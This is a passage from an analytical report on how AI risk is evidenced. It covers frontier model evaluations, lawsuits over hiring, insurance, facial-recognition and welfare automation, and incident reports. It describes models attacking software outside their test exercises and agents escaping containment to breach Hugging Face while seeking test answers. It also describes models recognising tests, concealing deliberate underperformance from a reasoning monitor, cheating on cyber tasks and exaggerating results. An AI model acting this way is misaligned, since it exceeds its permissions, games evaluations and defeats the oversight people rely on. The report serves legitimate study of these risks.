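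OpenAI's most direct evidence comes from laboratory tests on real software. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser. They could supervise the work but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

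These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". AISI's later result on Zero Energy fits the second condition better, since the models were given only a goal and devised new techniques, although in a simulation.

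OpenAI assessed its own model. It wrote the thresholds, chose most of the tests, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. A company has a commercial reason to rate its models as less dangerous, because a higher rating brings costly safeguards. But a Critical rating is also publicity for a powerful product. Outside checks matter. Michigan's researchers, for example, found Epic's sepsis model less accurate than the company had reported. They could use their own hospital's records, but outside testers of an unreleased model depend on the developer for access. OpenAI has also withheld the names of the products that Astra attacked, because the flaws may not yet be fixed. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents readers from checking the claim.

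OpenAI placed Astra at the High level for biological and chemical weapons, which covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI used four written tests of laboratory skill. The adjusted score in the table counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it gives an upper limit on the model's possible ability.

| Test | Score | Adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
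| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The result of the third test depends on the adjustment. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra passes the threshold only if it would have answered at least ten of those 16 questions correctly, and the refusals don't show whether it would have.

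The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that models with high scores on such tests may not be of practical help. OpenAI describes its High classification as a precaution and accepts that further laboratory trials could change it.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without people. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that three of the thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise its methods. The finding that Astra is not Critical in biology therefore depends on provisional thresholds.

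SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra before release. Astra had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two tests of virology troubleshooting, but it scored 61.6% on another biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. A newer model can improve in one part of a field and get worse in another, which a single rating such as "High" does not show.

### Unrequested actions in simulation

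Loss of control depends on both a model's abilities and what it does without being asked. In September 2026, AISI published a test of this unrequested behavior. The test gave models very hard simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses from the simulated internet, so no real system was at risk.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on.

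The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives results from what appears to be a different batch of AISI's runs. Astra acted outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the behaviour, but not all. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes went ahead despite writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

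AISI had switched off Astra's safety classifiers for cyber activity. It thought the test's main limitation was that the model may have behaved differently because it had detected signs of a simulation. The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often Astra attacks other people's software in ordinary use.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one, its researchers gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden target nearby that also held an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

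Both results can be correct, because the two tests offered different opportunities for misconduct and a model may have learned to avoid one kind without avoiding another. This makes it risky to call one model safer than another after a single test. It also means evaluators may miss failures they have not thought to look for, a problem AISI described as urgent and unsolved.

### Models that recognise a test

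Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can search it for signs that a model has recognised a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such signs in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs of one of Apollo's tests, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

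OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to AI models. An automated monitor issued 34 serious warnings about Astra's actions and 73 about GPT-5.6 Sol's. References to a possible test appeared in the reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model's reasoning contained such a reference, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious warnings than Sol.

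This check is useful, but it detects only awareness that a model puts into words. AISI found that Astra could do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved roughly half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate on problems that take less than four minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

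A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully because someone is checking, so the test understates the danger, or act more recklessly because nothing in a simulation is real, so the test overstates it. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. A model that is harmless when it correctly identifies a real environment could therefore still do damage when it mistakes one for a simulation.

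Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would make capability scores too low. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbagged in its real evaluations, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

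Cheating can inflate test scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions in cyber tests. Knowledge from training can also inflate scores. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known software flaws, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by using another it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

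### Safeguards switched off for testing

Evaluators switch off safeguards because a refusal can look like a lack of ability, as the biology questions show, and because governments want to know what would happen if an attacker got around the safeguards. But the resulting score describes a version of the model that most people can't use. To repeat the Zero Energy result on a real company, an attacker would need to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid its defenders or act faster than they do. AISI tested none of these steps and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

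This reassurance is weaker for models with publicly available weights, because developers can't monitor how people use their copies. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that the past gap does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

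Containing the test environment also matters more when models are tested without their safeguards. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

### Tests that models outgrow

AISI also uses a collection of shorter cyber tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

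By May, the collection had become too easy to measure the best models. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of more than eight hours in every attempt. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. When a model passes every task, the test can show only a minimum level for its ability.

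OpenAI has had the same problem. It has retired the two tests it once used to identify High ability in cybersecurity and is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests. Replacing a test makes it possible to tell models apart again, but interrupts the record that would show how fast their ability is growing.

Models may soon solve even a new test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Experts made the opposite mistake before Hong and colleagues' trial, expecting too much of the models. Since forecasts can err in either direction, they are a poor replacement for testing.

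### Success rates and error rates

A success rate from a capability evaluation measures something different from an error rate from an audit. Epic's original sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases among real patients at Michigan's hospitals, and a hospital that kept using the model on similar patients could expect it to miss a similar share. AISI's result of six successes in ten attempts estimates how often the same version of Mythos Preview would complete the same simulated network with the same budget.

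Forecasting harm from that figure requires several other numbers. Suppose that 100 groups a year want to attack a company, that one in ten can get a capable model without safeguards, that one in five of those gains a foothold, and that defenders stop half of the groups that gain one. If the model's success rate is 60%, the expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.6 a year. If the shares of groups that get a model, gain a foothold and get past defenders were each half as large, the result would be 0.075 a year, or about one attack every 13 years. Only the 60% comes from the evaluation, which measured it in a simulation. The other numbers here are invented, and a regulator would need to get real estimates from other sources.

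A single success in a capability evaluation is informative. When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, it showed that it could carry out such an attack, whereas a failure might only have meant that the budget was too small. A single error is much less informative in an audit of a predictive system. If a risk score wrongly flags one defendant, the auditor learns almost nothing about the score, because every imperfect tool makes such mistakes. The auditor has to count how often they happen and to whom.

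## Court cases, official inquiries and incident reports

Court cases and incident reports start from an event, such as a rejected job application or an intrusion into a company's computers, whereas researchers choose the questions for audits and laboratory tests in advance. Cases and reports often describe the event in more detail than an audit could, but much of that detail comes from people with a stake in the result. A plaintiff's account remains an allegation until the other side admits it or a court or inquiry finds it true after hearing evidence.

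When a defendant in an American civil case asks the judge to dismiss it before trial, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A plaintiff who wins at this stage still has to prove those claims.

### Job applicants against Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to employers. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the company in a federal court in California. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, he said that Workday's software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. Four other applicants later joined the case, *Mobley v. Workday*. One of them, Jill Hughes, said that some rejections wrongly stated that she did not meet a minimum requirement.

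In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed job applicants' claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated against them. She let them pursue a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. She also decided that Workday was not an employment agency, but let the case proceed on the theory that it could be treated as an employer. If higher courts accept that reasoning, a developer could be liable for biased hiring alongside the employers that use its software.

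The applicants allege that Workday's tools ranked candidates, rejected some of them automatically, and disadvantaged older people, disabled people and certain racial groups. They also allege that the software uses signals such as gaps in employment history, which could count against people who have been ill. Workday says the claims are false, that employers make the hiring decisions, and that its software looks only at qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. Excluding those traits does not answer a disparate impact claim. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited did not use race, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

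In June 2026 Lin allowed most of the case to continue, including claims under California law from people who live elsewhere. The applicants had argued that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, stressed that the decision was not a ruling on the merits.

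The current dispute is over which applicants may sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants join a collective action over age discrimination. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the applicants' lawyers, invited people to join if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 when they applied. More than 15,000 people joined. The applicants have also asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

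Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two documents that Workday filed in reply on 10 November. The company objects that the nationwide classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers. It adds that the case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

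These objections have some force, since an applicant whom no tool scored has no claim based on its scores. But applicants can't see which features an employer switched on, so Workday and its customers hold the evidence they need. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the age group. If Workday wins, the group's members would have to sue one by one, which few people would do over a rejected application. So far, Workday has not admitted discrimination and no court has found any.

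### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing stay

In the spring of 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023, the same month that the news site STAT exposed the software behind such decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the suit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

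nH Predict is software owned by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient with records of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient should need. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used the forecast to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage.

Internal naviHealth documents weaken that defence. The company's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, that is about five hours. If the target applied to the average stay rather than to each one, staff would have had more room to depart from the forecast for individual patients, but still a strong reason to follow it.

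The best-known number in the case is a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so it is unknown how many of them were wrong. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 90%.

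Insurers' denials are also often reversed when nH Predict played no part. In 2023 the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, a form of public health insurance for older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, or roughly 300,000. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over stays in skilled nursing facilities succeeded, compared with 97% when naviHealth had processed the request. The small difference suggests that much of the problem lies in how insurers deny care, whether or not they use this tool.

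In 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to continue and dismissed most of the others. The case was still under way in October 2026, and no court had found that nH Predict caused a wrongful denial. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit.

### An arrest in Tennessee for thefts in North Dakota

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and forged identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the forged cards through facial-recognition software, which returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, then obtained a warrant for Lipps's arrest.

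Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She was held for more than three months in Tennessee, then in North Dakota until Christmas Eve. Her lawyer produced bank records indicating that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the detective, prosecutors and a judge then agreed to drop the charges while the investigation continued. Part of her time in the Tennessee jail was also for unrelated probation violations, so the false match does not account for all of her time in custody.

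Fargo has admitted some of what went wrong. Dave Zibolski, then its police chief, said in March 2026 that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run the banks' surveillance photographs through the software. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city has since acknowledged in court that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition.

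Lipps is suing the city and Heck for $10 million. She alleges that Heck presented an unverified lead as a positive identification and ignored visible differences, including a tattoo on her neck that the suspect lacked. She also says she lost her home and car while in jail. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports a further allegation that West Fargo's police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing supported it.

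The city denies that Heck misrepresented the match and says investigators also used other methods. It has asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). No court had ruled on that request by early December.

That November, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit brought by Alain Vizcay Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on AI's "uncorroborated conclusion" that someone committed a crime. A North Dakota court does not have to follow this ruling, but if it did, the Lipps case would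 depend largely on what other evidence Heck had when he asked for the warrant.

Some of these cases end in a settlement, without a ruling on what happened or a finding about the technology. Kylese Perryman spent five days in jail and 30 days on home monitoring after a mistaken identification in Minnesota in 2021. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports that the city of Bloomington has agreed to pay him and to change how it alerts other police forces about suspects.

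### Robodebt, a fixed rule applied to a whole country

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm simple automation can do when a government applies it to hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme applied a fixed rule to welfare payments and was not trained on past cases, so it was neither a frontier model nor a predictive system of the kind compared here.

The rule took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. The rule would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she claimed benefits, and the government would then demand money back from her.

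Unlike the American cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme has led to official findings. A court ruled it illegal, and a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, later called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

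Victims began a class action in 2019, and the government settled it the following year. The commission then uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement, and the victims' lawyers reopened the case. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

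### Espionage with Anthropic's coding agent

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group working for the Chinese state. The company discovered the activity on its own service, investigated it, closed the accounts and notified the organisations.

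Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. It reported that Claude had exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented results, which slowed the attackers down. Some outside security specialists doubted that the model had worked so independently, and objected that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

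The dispute is about how much the AI added. The attackers chose the targets and wanted the information, so this was deliberate misuse rather than a loss of control. Skilled groups also carried out such campaigns before language models existed. Measuring the AI's contribution would require knowing how many organisations the same people could have entered without Claude, and Anthropic's disclosure did not include that comparison.

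### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software in an environment that should have been isolated. Agents running on the models escaped and, without anyone ordering it, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They remained active there for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The state of California puts the number of agents at about 700.

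The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five of its customers' datasets, all apparently linked to tests of hacking ability, and that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. Its investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI first treated the intrusion as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models that used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models.

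Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Both companies then investigated, and OpenAI brought in outside advisers. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, and California sued the company on 16 November.

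The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It says OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, tested them with weak containment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This reply does not rebut the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a danger that every major laboratory has recognised is easier to foresee.

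California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told the state's investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent reaching a website during a test that was supposed to be offline.

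A later incident suggests that detecting a problem quickly does not ensure a quick response. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent left its environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before a person intervened. No court has ruled on any of California's allegations.

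### Three organisations and an Australian health portal

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in the misconfigured environments that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe. Checking the set-up carefully before each test could have prevented the breaches. OpenAI's containment, by contrast, had to withstand a model that was working against it.

California's complaint against OpenAI also alleges that the company's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The systems involved include a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The allegation does not establish how many patients' records the models accessed, if any, or that anyone lost money or treatment as a result.

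### The cases side by side

| Case | Who was affected | Deaths or injuries | Money | One incident or many | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | More than 15,000 people in the age group; possibly millions in the proposed classes | None reported | No damages awarded | Many hiring decisions | A rejected applicant sued |
| nH Predict | Number unknown | None established in court | No damages awarded | Many coverage decisions | Journalists and a patient's family |
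| Angela Lipps | One person | Nearly six months in custody | $10 million claimed | One arrest | Her lawyer produced bank records |
| Robodebt | Hundreds of thousands of people | At least three known suicides | More than A$2.4 billion | Many demands for repayment | Victims' lawsuits and a royal commission |
| Espionage campaign | About 30 organisations targeted, a few entered | None reported | Unknown | One campaign, many targets | Anthropic found it on its own service |
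| Hugging Face | One company and five customer datasets | None reported | Unknown | One intrusion | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations | None reported | Unknown | Several breaches | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Australian Medicare portal | Number unknown | None reported | Unknown | One alleged incident | Described among the incidents in California's case |

The human losses in the first four rows are larger and better established than those in the last four. But most of the losses in the first four rows come from Robodebt, which was not a predictive system, and the harms in the Workday and nH Predict cases are still only alleged. Lipps's detention is the only harm in the table that came from a narrow AI system and that the authorities have at least partly acknowledged.

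### Measured against the legal threshold

None of these frontier incidents is known to have reached California's single-incident threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (5 November 2026), the law firm Baker Botts concluded that the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. That conclusion covers only what the companies disclosed. Press accounts of California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed eleven days later, describe additional incidents but no deaths or damage on such a scale.

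Other lawsuits do concern deaths. Scripps News reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. If the states prove their case, a general-purpose model will have contributed to severe harm. But that harm would have occurred across separate conversations, and a test based on single incidents does not count the total.

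Robodebt comes closest to the financial figure. The scheme's total cost was A$2.4 billion, or about US$1.6 billion at the exchange rate TRT World used when the government announced the second settlement. TRT World converted A$475 million to US$308.66 million, a rate of about 65 US cents to the Australian dollar.

The answer is less clear from the settlements alone. In the first, the government agreed to refund about A$720 million, cancel about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. With the A$475 million from the second, the total is about A$1.7 billion, or US$1.1 billion. Without the cancelled demands, it is about US$850 million.

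Even the highest of these sums would not meet the test. Refunds and compensation for distress are not damage to property in the ordinary sense. A court might treat money the government wrongly took as lost property, but the losses came from hundreds of thousands of separate demands over several years rather than from a single incident, and no frontier model was involved.

The same would apply to a large judgment against Workday. If two million applicants had each lost a hypothetical $500 in wages, the total would be $1 billion. This would be lost income, spread over thousands of hiring decisions and caused by a system that the law does not cover.

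The frontier incidents did too little damage to count as catastrophes. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident appear to have sought only the answers to a test, and this narrow aim, rather than OpenAI's containment, limited the damage. An agent with the same access and a different aim could have done more harm, although nobody can say how much from this case alone.

### How many cases go unreported

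One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can fail to notice hundreds of its agents attacking another company. The Lipps case shows that a false match can put someone in jail for months, even though police departments and software companies describe matches as only leads.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of runs, which California's figure does not include. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would amount to about one in 125 runs if there were 10,000 runs, but about one in 125,000 if there were ten million. A rising count could mean that agents are escaping more often, that developers are running more of them, or that monitoring has improved.

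The figures for wrongful arrests have the same gap. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, knows of at least 16 people whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. That count doesn't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because it doesn't include the total number of searches. It is a minimum, because defendants may never learn that software suggested their names. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy, said that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

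Harm from predictive systems tends to become public when an affected person suspects a tool, finds a lawyer and forces a company or government to hand over records. This process takes years and favours people with clear losses and good documents. Lipps had bank records from the relevant days, whereas a job applicant has only a rejection email. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court has not yet examined whether Workday's tools discriminate.

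A frontier incident is more likely to affect an organisation with its own security staff, who can detect an intruder and have reasons to report it. The developer also has logs of what its model did. That is why details of the Hugging Face intrusion appeared within weeks. But outsiders can't see those logs unless the developer shares them or a government demands them, and the developer decides which incidents to announce. Only 27 incidents were public, and the figure of more than 80 emerged only because California had the power to ask for it.

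## Surveys and studies of what researchers publish

Audits, trials and lawsuits take time and money. Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of an AI catastrophe diverts these resources from addressing existing harms.

### The distraction claim

*Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts resources and legislative attention. Marsh objected to the Bletchley Park summit on similar grounds.

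*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two causal steps. Such talk must first have some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that effect must then draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry that followed it. They accept that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms, but question whether talk of existential risk is what gives those executives their prominence.

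### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risk draws the public's concern away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

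Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

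| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The only fall, in May, had a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment did not repeat it, and its result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely, at least among the Americans who took part in June.

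This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but it is little evidence about institutions. A participant can rate two dangers highly at once, whereas a legislature that spends a month on one bill has less time for others. Years of news coverage may also affect people differently from five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

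Funding for at least one prominent group rose after public concern about extinction surged. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. But one funder's grants can't show what the whole field would have received without that surge, or whether legislators or enforcement agencies changed their priorities.

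### Who writes papers with whom

Academic research on AI risk has two main branches. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use, while AI safety covers how to keep capable systems under control and prevent misuse or catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often researchers in the two fields work together.

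The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They also mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

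They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people in the same field. Random pairing would produce about 50%, given the number of collaborations in each field. But 51% of the 4,564 authors had work that touched both fields, and the published percentages are consistent with every collaborator belonging to only one. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. The 83.1% figure describes the separation between specialists and obscures the mixed authors, who are the largest group.

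Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

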